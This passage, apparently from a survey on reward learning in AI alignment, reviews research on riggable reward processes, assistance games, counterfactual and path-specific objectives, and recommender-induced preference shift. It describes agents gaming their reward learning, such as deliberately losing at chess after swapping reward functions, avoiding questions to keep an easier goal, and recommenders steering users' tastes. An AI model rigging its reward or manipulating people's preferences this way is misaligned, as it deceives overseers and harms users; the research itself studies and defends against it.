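Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10, and asking the father to a reward of 1. The process is riggable, because the child can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask. The child learns nothing from either conversation, having already known both answers.

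The child follows the same rule in both cases, which is to do what the parent says. The rule amounts to learning only if the parents' answers reflect something that was settled before the child chose whom to ask. (If each parent's answer is independent and equally likely to go either way, the process is unriggable but still influenceable.)

### Losing at chess on purpose

Passing the weaker test doesn't prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin flip to decide its side. On heads it plays white and its reward is 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and its reward is 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without changing which side it plays on heads or tails.

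The process is unriggable. With or without the swap, there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win and a 50 per cent chance that it will be rewarded for a black win. But after a swap, it always earns its reward by losing. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

The average looks right because it ignores which reward function goes with which side of the coin. The process fails the stronger test, because in an uninfluenceable process the way the coin lands would determine the reward function, and nothing the agent did beforehand could reverse the connection.

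### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose the child knows that the parents disagree and loses 1 point for asking the mother now, whichever career turns out to be right.

| Whom the child asks | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function | Function the child adopts | Reward the child receives |
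|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both functions. The child still asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1, and so accepts a certain loss of one point to get the easier goal.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows the best policy for that process. They also proved that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another while treating mixtures consistently, so that a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

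Under the theorem, a riggable agent doesn't always waste reward, since its particular set of reward functions may never lead it to. But the way it learns is still faulty, and the same learning procedure would lead to waste with different reward functions.

### Two experiments with riggable agents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this behaviour with a small gridworld version of the child's problem. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. The agent earns 10 for reaching the money under the banker function and 1 for reaching the stethoscope under the doctor function. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function is half banker and half doctor.

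They trained the agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set-up. For comparison, they trained a second agent that used the answer the mother would give, whether or not it went to ask her. They treated that answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | Agent | What it learns to do | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward under the correct function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | comparison | goes straight to the money | 9.9 | 9.9 |
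| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | standard | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | comparison | goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both "doctor" | standard | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |

In the first set-up, the standard agent asks the mother a question whose answer is already certain. It takes four extra steps to get her answer because its reward function becomes fully "banker" only once she has said "banker".

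In the second set-up, the standard agent has a reason not to ask. If it asked, it would have to work towards the stethoscope, which is worth only 1. It can instead keep its half-and-half function by not asking. The money is then worth 5, or 4.9 after the 0.1 penalty for one step, even though it is worth nothing under the correct function.

The process is still riggable in the second set-up, where the parents agree, because the standard agent's reward function depends on what it is told and the agent can choose not to ask either of them. A direct learner's reward function depends on what it knows. If it knew both parents would say "doctor", it would already believe that medicine was the right career, and avoiding the conversation wouldn't change that belief.

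### The model that links feedback to value

To infer Θ∗ from feedback, a direct learner needs a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want. In Everitt and colleagues' notation, this is P(Dₜ₊₁ | Θ∗, Sₜ, Aₜ), the probability of each possible piece of feedback given the person's true reward function, the situation and what the agent has just done.

The designer has to supply this model because the agent can't learn it from experience. The agent can record that a user clicked on a post, but it never observes whether the post was what the user really wanted, so it has nothing to check the model against.

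A common assumption is that people are roughly rational, so they usually pick better options and rarely make serious mistakes. This assumption is easy to get wrong. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that someone who lost a chess game through a blunder had wanted to lose. The assumption fits even less well when the agent has corrupted the feedback, since a person who has been deceived or worn down may no longer be acting on what they want in any orderly way.

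A wrong model doesn't always give the agent a reason to manipulate people. Suppose the designer's model leaves out the fact that flattery raises ratings. An agent that uses this model both to predict ratings and to interpret them will see no advantage in flattering anyone, though if it happens to flatter a user, it will take the higher ratings at face value. The danger is greater if the agent learns from experience how people respond but still uses the designer's model to interpret their responses. It can then predict that flattery will lead it to a more favourable conclusion. If its reward depends on that conclusion, the process is riggable.

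Even an honest mistake can leave a person unable to correct the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding building blocks, and the robot has to work out which of two shapes the person wants. For the shape the person wants, the next block has to go at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, added in either order.

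The robot assumes that the person builds as if they were alone. If the person puts a block at the side, that was certain under the right shape and had a probability of ½ under the wrong one. So a robot that gave the right shape a probability of b now gives it

b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b).

If b was ¼, the result is 0.4, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. Putting the block on top would have made the robot more confident in that shape. Whenever b starts below ⅓, no move by the person will make the robot switch to the right shape in time.

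Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person chooses moves to communicate. On that assumption, someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top to make this clear, so the robot rules out that shape when it sees a block at the side. They argue that this gives people more control even when the assumption isn't accurate. But a person who wanted the other shape and wasn't trying to communicate might well start at the side, and the robot would then be confidently wrong about what they wanted.

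Everitt and colleagues suggest a safeguard against bad models, borrowed from the TI-ignoring agents. The agent learns about Θ∗ but plans as if its learning process will never change, so it has no reason to stop the user from replacing that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can install a process that outputs the current implemented reward function. This restores human control but gives up the guarantee that learning is uninfluenceable, because a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. To make learning uninfluenceable, designers must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

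### Assistance games since 2025

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

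A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly at this. Its early guesses about the house were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to search for good actions. With a simulated person, it built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert cut them only to 241. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections, for example by removing several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

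The designer's model of people was again essential. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models. The ones that assumed people were near-optimal builders predicted real behaviour poorly. The best model combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions.

They also propose training language models this way instead of using current methods based on human ratings. One language model would play a user with a particular task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Fooling the simulated user wouldn't help the assistant, because the judge would evaluate it against the real task.

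Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have since applied assistance games to language-model agents without further training. Their system, REVOIR, lists several guesses about what the user means and weights each one. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59 per cent of users' preferences, while a system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Counting the burden explicitly partly answers the worry that an assistant would ask too many questions, though someone still has to decide how much weight the burden gets. Ordinary reasoning models had the opposite fault and asked for less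 clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

These results make the approach look more practical than it did in 2016, although Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe assistance games as intractable in general. They are weaker evidence that the approach suits real human values. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each participant a blueprint of the house to build, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave each simulated user a definite intention. The experiments show that an assistant can discover an assigned goal, but they don't test whether people have a fixed goal when nobody has given them one.

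One alternative avoids inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. The assistant is meant to bring people quickly to points where they have many choices, whatever they then choose.

Supporters of assistance games have extended them to people who are irrational or who don't yet know their own preferences. In both extensions there is still a fact for the machine to learn, even if the person is a poor guide to it. Russell acknowledges that preferences that change are harder to deal with. He asks whether a machine in 2022 should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, and he warns that it might gradually make people's preferences easier to satisfy. In the original game the robot can't change the person's preferences,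 because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as "static".

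## The view that outcomes should be scored by what the person would have wanted without the AI

A direct learner needs a fact about what the person wants that its own actions cannot change. If there is no such fact, designers can instead use what the person would have said, or come to want, if the AI had not interfered. The AI can't alter this, because it concerns a course of events in which the AI did something else. The person's hypothetical answer doesn't have to reveal a latent value, and it can be confused or differ from one year to the next.

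Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with an example. Suppose someone tells a new agent to maximise the reward function that was written in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can only find out what that function was. If the instruction instead refers to the function that *will* be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write an easy one and put it there. The instruction could also refer to the function that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it gains nothing by doing so, because this doesn't help it learn what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

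### Fixing a baseline policy

Armstrong and colleagues show that the same move makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a *baseline policy*, a default way of behaving that the agent doesn't get to optimise. The agent then uses the reward function that the learning process would have produced under that policy. If ρ is the original process, μ an environment, h a complete history and π₀ the baseline policy, the new process gives each reward function R the probability

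P(R | η, μ) = the sum over all h of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

In a given environment, the baseline policy leads to each history with some probability, and the original process assigns probabilities to the reward functions based on each history. The result depends on the environment and the baseline policy, but not on what the agent actually does.

The comparison agent in the gridworld about the child's career worked this way. Its baseline policy was to walk east to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues also ran a set-up in which each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The standard agent asked the father, who was closer, and expected a reward of 5.2. The comparison agent walked to the mother and expected 5.0. But the parents disagreed half the time, and the standard agent then pursued a career the mother had not named. Judged by her answers,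 it earned only 2.45 on average.

That judgement assumes the mother is right, and she is right only because the designers chose a baseline that leads to her. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Using the rewards in the gridworld, other baselines would give these results:

| Baseline policy | Counterfactual reward function | What the agent does | Reward it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
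| Ask the mother | banker | takes the money | 9.9 |
| Ask the father | doctor | takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Ask nobody | half banker, half doctor | takes the money | 4.9 |

The agent can't change any of these functions, so every row passes the test for uninfluenceable learning. But the designer has chosen the child's career by choosing the baseline.

### Two copies of the world

Everitt and colleagues represent the design as a causal influence diagram with two copies of most of the world. One copy shows what really happens, and the other is an imagined world in which the agent follows a baseline they call the safe policy. The reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ), where the state Sₜ comes from the real copy and the reward function Θ̃ₜ from the imagined one. The agent's actions influence Sₜ but not Θ̃ₜ. Because Θ̃ₜ has a time index, the person's hypothetical wishes can change over time.

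If the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the only reason such an agent could have to influence its real reward function is to make it more informative about the imagined one. As with direct learning, the agent might still interrogate the user.

A direct learner can never check its model of how feedback relates to what people want. A counterfactual agent avoids this problem because it only has to predict what feedback people would give, and it can observe how they respond in different situations. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to do this if the processes behind the reward function are stable and work the same way in both copies of the world. The agent can also plan for changes it expects the user to make, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if the user will never make them.

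Doing nothing would fail as the safe policy in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. If the baseline agent stood still, the user would never correct the reversed reward function. The counterfactual reward function would then always reward rocks, and the real agent would keep collecting them even after the user had corrected the actual reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore suppose that the safe policy goes to the user and stays there. This gives the right answer, but only because the designer already knew that visiting the user was the right way to settle what should be rewarded.

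The drawback they identify is that the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. For example, a household robot's safe policy might be to ask its owner for instructions and then wait. The real robot scratches the floor while moving furniture, and the owner tells it to be more careful with floors. Under the safe policy, the robot would never have moved anything and the owner would never have complained, so the counterfactual reward function may give no weight to scratches. People often find out what they object to by watching what a machine does, and a cautious policy leaves out those objections. The safeguard that Everitt and colleagues suggest for direct learners, which lets the user replace the whole learning process, is available here too.

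### Cutting the paths through a person

A counterfactual reward function stops the agent from gaining by changing how outcomes are scored. But a person's preferences also affect what the person does, as the cook's did in the kitchen, so the agent could still gain by changing them. Everitt and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the reward function is private. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives don't need that assumption.

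Their method first separates the delicate part of the state, written Z, from the ordinary part. A reward for Z can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank people's political views, for instance, or the law may forbid rewarding a trading agent for moving a market price. If Z is the reward function's code, a penalty for modifying it is hard to enforce, because the modified function may no longer include that penalty.

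The designers then delete the arrows that lead into later delicate states from the agent's actions and from the ordinary state. This leaves no directed path from an action to the delicate state, and so no control incentive over it. When the agent considers an action a, it calculates

the total reward if it does a, while Z develops as it would have done after a default action ā.

The delicate state still affects the rest of the world and the reward.

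The agent therefore needs an estimate of how Z would have developed, its "natural" course. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one:

| Method | How it estimates the natural course | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulates what would happen to Z under a trusted default policy | The designers can simulate the whole system well |
| State baseline | Applies a rule for how Z changes from one step to the next | The designers know how Z usually changes |
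| Fixed state | Keeps Z as it is now | Z can be recorded and should change little |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and treat the other two as rules of thumb. All three remove the control incentive even if the estimate is wrong, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. A designer who badly misjudges how someone's tastes would have developed may get a system that serves the person poorly, but the system still won't gain by changing those tastes. Removing the incentive therefore requires neither a latent value nor a correct counterfactual.

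### Why experiments can't supply the answer

A control group can show how people's tastes develop on average when they don't use a system, but path-specific objectives usually require information that no experiment can provide.

Suppose a recommender shows someone a good post, and the person comes back the next day because of it. The visit leads to more clicks, but it also exposes the person to more posts, which change their tastes. The designers want to credit the recommender for the clicks and leave out any effect of the changed tastes. To measure the remaining effect directly, an experimenter would need the same person both to come back, so that the visit could lead to clicks, and to stay away, so that it couldn't change their tastes.

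The difficulty arises whenever the action influences something that lies both on a path the designers keep and on a path they cut. In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram, the next ordinary state lies on both, because it leads to later rewards directly and also through the delicate state. The problem disappears if the agent looks only one step ahead. In a simulation, designers can manage it by making extra assumptions about how random events in the real and imagined versions are related. For real people, nobody can check these assumptions directly, because only one of the two versions ever happens. Designers who adopt this approach because they can't observe a person's true values therefore still have to rely on something they can't observe.

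### Other designs as special cases

Many of the other designs are path-specific objectives with a particular choice of delicate state and natural course. Current-RF optimization and the frozen preference model both keep the delicate state fixed. Counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline, with the added assumption that the delicate state doesn't directly affect the ordinary one. Standard reinforcement learning is also a path-specific objective if the "natural" course is whatever the agent's own actions would bring about.

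The scheme also covers some proposals that look different. In decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent gets feedback on a different action from the one it takes, so it can't raise an action's rating by taking that action and corrupting the feedback. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed moving recommender systems between groups of users, so a system is less likely to benefit from the changes it has caused. Each system eventually returns to the same users, so this weakens the incentive to change them but doesn't remove it.

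The designs on Farquhar and colleagues' list let the person's preferences or reward function change and then leave some of the changes out of the calculation. The list doesn't include direct learning, which makes the reward depend on a value that the agent's actions never affect, so there is no causal path to cut.

### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment used the ice-cream example. They compared the agents' rewards with the score, hidden from the agents, that penalises pushing the person into the river. They also tested a version of the path-specific agent that had a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step.

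| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average with the penalty for pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | pushes the person, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, error-prone | usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The error-prone agent gets more reward because it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident and then takes the short route. It has no reason to help the person out, because the method removes an incentive to do harm but doesn't add one to repair it.

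The second experiment simulated a recommender system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return. At intervals, the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a system may properly earn loyalty through good service. To remove the incentive to change users' interests, they scored each recommender as if those interests had followed their natural course. Their policy baseline for that course was a recommender that picked articles at random.

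Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions of the method slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing slightly better than the others. Accuracy and loyalty hardly changed, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Moving recommenders between groups of users seemed to work better at first but led to more drift in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

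Some drift remained under every method. In this simulation, people's interests change faster when they see the same topic more often, and accurate recommendations increase that repetition. Much of the drift therefore came from accurate recommendations and required no incentive to change anyone.

### Whether removing the incentive is enough

Control incentives were meant to cover only some of the things an agent changes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced them because an earlier definition included things that an agent would like to change but can't. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. In the paper's own example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has a control incentive over attendance, which the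 decision affects and which affects the results, but not over student illness, which the decision can't affect. If online lectures also emptied the campus café, the café would lose money, but the lecturer would have no control incentive over its takings because they make no difference to the test.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate state is stable. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Reward-function code on an isolated computer may be stable in this way. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable too, because people already hold them despite many competing influences. But they have no general way to prove stability. Evidence for it is always a matter of degree, and one bad outcome is enough to refute it. Their own recommender simulation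 turned out to be unstable.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised the related objection in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) that an agent can systematically affect something without any incentive to do so, if that thing is correlated with what earns reward. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the content users like best, judged by their present opinions, also radicalises them. A recommender scored by those opinions would keep showing them this content. It would earn no reward for radicalising them, but they would end up much as if it had set out to do so.

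Cases like these led Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 work on changing preferences, to use a broader definition. They compare how a person's reward function would develop under the AI's policy with how it would develop under an inaction policy, which never does anything. An objective creates an incentive for influence if, for every policy π* that is optimal under it,

P(reward functions over time | π*) ≠ P(reward functions over time | inaction).

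This definition of an incentive for influence counts side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its objective has nothing to do with people, but if random behaviour happens to shift their preferences, the objective creates an incentive for influence. An accurate recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation also has such an incentive, even after they have cut every path.

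The two definitions give different answers because they serve different purposes. Farquhar and colleagues' definition identifies agents that would benefit from finding new ways to change people, and such agents become more dangerous as they get better at planning. That is a good reason to remove control incentives even where side effects remain. But side effects won't necessarily stay small as systems improve, since greater accuracy made the drift faster in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues' definition covers this drift, but it also covers a tutor who gets a pupil interested in chemistry. Applying it shows designers that a system will change people, but they still have to decide whether the change is acceptable.

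### Penalising the change itself

Designers worried about side effects can measure how a system changes people and penalise the change directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of what a recommender had shown users and what the users had chosen, to predict how tastes would develop under a new recommender before anyone deployed it. They then trained the new recommender to do well on three measures at once: engagement as judged by users' tastes as they develop, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations.

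They tested this on simulated users, whom they made easier to predict if they had certain tastes, so that a recommender could gain by moving them there. Some of the recommenders planned ahead, and others, called myopic, considered only the next choice. With full access to the simulated users, the average scores were:

| Recommender | By tastes as they develop | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
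|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

The first recommender scored best when judged by the tastes it had given its users and very badly when judged by the tastes they started with. The penalty largely reversed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, although a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30 per cent. The sum also favours the penalised recommenders, because it adds up the three measures they were trained on. More impressively, the method still worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, where the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

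To infer tastes from clicks, however, Carroll and colleagues had to assume a rule for how people choose given their tastes, which brings back the direct learner's problem of modelling how behaviour relates to what people want. A counterfactual agent avoids that problem when it predicts something observable, such as a rating or a setting in a program, but not when it needs to infer the preferences behind a person's choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of a preference "assumes that there is such a thing as fixed preferences". In their model, users' tastes change over time, but each user has definite tastes at every moment.

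### Choosing what "without the AI" means

Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline was how a person's tastes would develop if they had access to all content, could take it all in and had full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. These remove the system's ability to steer users but still influence them. In the simulation, random recommendations moved users' tastes in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

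Choosing a baseline is even harder for an assistant that someone uses every day. If the assistant suddenly did nothing, the person would react to its silence, so this baseline wouldn't show how they would have lived if they had never had it. The designer also has to decide whether the baseline excludes only this assistant or every similar system. If most people use such systems, a person without this assistant would use a competitor's, and people who use none may be hard to find.

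The available data may also become less useful as AI spreads. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines a feedback loop in which language models learn from people, influence them and then learn from them again. The paper doesn't test counterfactual objectives, but such a loop would make it harder to find evidence of what people would think without the models.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that an inaction policy is difficult to define in practice, and argued that designers should be especially cautious about influence where that policy is hardest to define. They also questioned whether what people would want without the AI should carry so much weight. People can become lonelier or more prejudiced without an AI's influence, and an AI that scores outcomes by what they would then want does not help them to want something better.

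## The view that there is no single true value to find

Suppose someone rates a chatbot's blunt advice highly on Monday and rates similar advice poorly on Thursday. Perhaps the person has no settled view about blunt advice, and each rating reflects whatever was on their mind at the time. Perhaps they do have a settled view, but one rating was a mistake and nobody can tell which. Or perhaps they liked bluntness on Monday and no longer did by Thursday, so both ratings were right.

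People who doubt that there is a "true" human value often don't distinguish three possibilities, each of which calls for a different argument. If there is no fact about what a person wants, more data can't reveal one. If there is a hidden fact, an AI might find it with better assumptions about how people make mistakes. If the person's wants change, an AI could learn all of them and still not know which to serve.

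### Answers that depend on the question

A 1950 survey asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, and then whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. In that order, 36 per cent agreed for the communist journalists and 66 per cent for the American ones. When the questions came in the opposite order, support was 73 per cent for the communist journalists and 90 per cent for the American ones.

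Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on uninfluenceable learning, discusses these figures in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017). He suspects that few respondents had firm views about press freedom or national security, and that most were weakly attached to both until the first question brought one of them to mind. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answers showed their real values.

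Someone who believes in true values could reply that the respondents cared about treating both countries alike. When each question came first, support for admitting American journalists was 54 points higher than for admitting communist ones. When each came second, it was 7 points lower, as if respondents were matching the answer they had just given. Equal treatment would be a stable value, but it doesn't determine whether to admit the journalists, because letting both groups in and keeping both out would each satisfy it.

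Armstrong's *Learning values, or defining them?* distinguishes questions of fact from questions of definition. There either is or isn't a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, even if nobody ever looks. But people can know all the relevant facts about Argentina's 1986 World Cup match against England, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed it, and still dispute what it means to say Argentina "really beat" England. Armstrong thinks researchers often treat human values like the teapot when values are more like the football match. On this view, their procedures for discovering a person's true reward function are actually definitions of it.

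When faults appear, someone who believes in a hidden true function will try to make the procedure more accurate, while someone who sees the procedure as a definition will ask whether it is a good definition. Similarly, if the official result defines who won a match, there is still the question of what to do about fouls the referee missed.

If there is no single true value to find, an AI may also be able to manipulate what counts as human values. In *Learning values versus learning knowledge*, Armstrong points out that an AI could learn what people mean by "chocolate bar" well enough, though nobody can define the term exactly. But if designers tell it to make chocolate bars and leave the definition open, it may be able to rig the definition. Similarly, if people's future values depend on chance events, a powerful AI can arrange those events. But if designers ignore everything that depends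 on chance, people's values leave many questions unanswered, and the AI lacks guidance on what to do.

Psychologists had reached a similar view of preferences by experiment. Standard theories of rational choice assume *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking about someone's preferences should produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describe how people's rankings differ systematically depending on whether they choose between options or price them. In the classic case, people choose a bet with a high chance of a small win over a bet with a low chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering rather than merely reveal them. He asked in what sense preferences exist if different procedures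 rank the options differently.

Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted during a decision but had returned to baseline after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without committing themselves to those preferences in later decisions. But the return to baseline suggests that people had something fairly stable to return to. These experiments make it hard to believe that people always answer from values they already had. They don't show that people have no such values, and few people's dislike of severe pain depends on how a question is worded.

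### Values without a common scale

A person can also have firm values and still be unable to rank all the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may consider neither option better without considering them equally good, which the paper calls a *preferential gap*.

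Philosophers often test for such a gap by slightly improving one option. If the two countries were equally good, a slightly higher salary in the secure one should settle the choice. If the person still can't choose, the options were not equal. A reward function can't represent this kind of gap because it gives each outcome a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people make decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then tries to weigh these evaluations against each other, and then acts. Preferences come from the weighing, which sometimes gives no result and so leaves them incomplete. Since experiments have found that some people's preferences are incomplete, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

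This view leaves an AI plenty to learn. The person in the example cares about both freedom and security, and an AI could score each separately and point out when the choice is hard. But it can't learn an exchange rate between them, because the person doesn't have one.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Even if a person does have a complete reward function, an AI has to infer it from the person's behaviour, and people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem by dividing a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The AI sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

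For example, suppose a man eats an apple on calm days and crisps on stressful ones. Here are four explanations, all of which fit perfectly:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he chooses | What a helpful AI would give him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 for the snack he eats, 0 for the other | takes the highest reward | apples on calm days, crisps on stressful ones |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 for the snack he eats, 0 for the other | takes the lowest reward | crisps on calm days, apples on stressful ones |
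| Fixed habit | 0 for everything | ignores rewards | anything |
| Weak-willed | 1 for an apple, 0 for crisps, every day | takes the highest reward when calm and the lowest when stressed | apples every day |

Many people would choose the weak-willed explanation, but the rational, anti-rational and habit explanations can explain any behaviour. Watching the man for longer won't rule them out, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI can already predict what he will do in every situation. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is more behaviour to explain, and an anti-rational man might misreport what he wants.

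Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for any planner and reward function that fit the man's behaviour, a short addition runs the planner on the reward function to produce his behaviour. Another short addition turns the behaviour into one of the three all-purpose explanations, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. These explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one that fits.

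Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the program. So even the weak-willed explanation has a reversed version of about the same complexity, in which the man wants crisps every day. We therefore can't use simplicity to choose between a reward function and its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the all-purpose ones. A full account of someone's biases has to include how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The proofs about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone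 could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

In practice, an AI therefore needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. It can't get these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when others are irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest *resource rationality*, which treats apparent mistakes as sensible uses of limited time, memory and attention. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. An AI that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer, and would have little reason to consider that a person might systematically defeat their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann had already discussed related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice.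 Explaining biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced also assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. Resource rationality doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it is a normative assumption of the kind they say an AI needs.

The result doesn't show that people have no true values. We confidently reject the anti-rational explanation, perhaps rightly, but an AI needs some basis for rejecting it before it can recognise manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI manipulates a person when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their reward function very badly. Under the rational explanation, the man's behaviour always serves his reward function perfectly, so an AI that filled his life with stress and sold him crisps would not be manipulating him by this definition.

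### Correcting the answers or improving the person

In an appendix to their work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to find a person's true reward function, supposing there is one, and doubt that either will work. The first is for an AI to correct the errors in the person's feedback. The second is to put the person in a condition where their feedback needs no correction.

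The usual model for correcting feedback, called Boltzmann rationality, gives each choice c a probability proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is its value to the person and β measures how reliably they choose well. If β is 1, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one option over another worth one point less. The model allows for random slips, but many human errors are systematic, such as those caused by the wording of a question. Carroll and colleagues see no prospect of writing down all of these errors. Trying to learn them together with the person's goals raises the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

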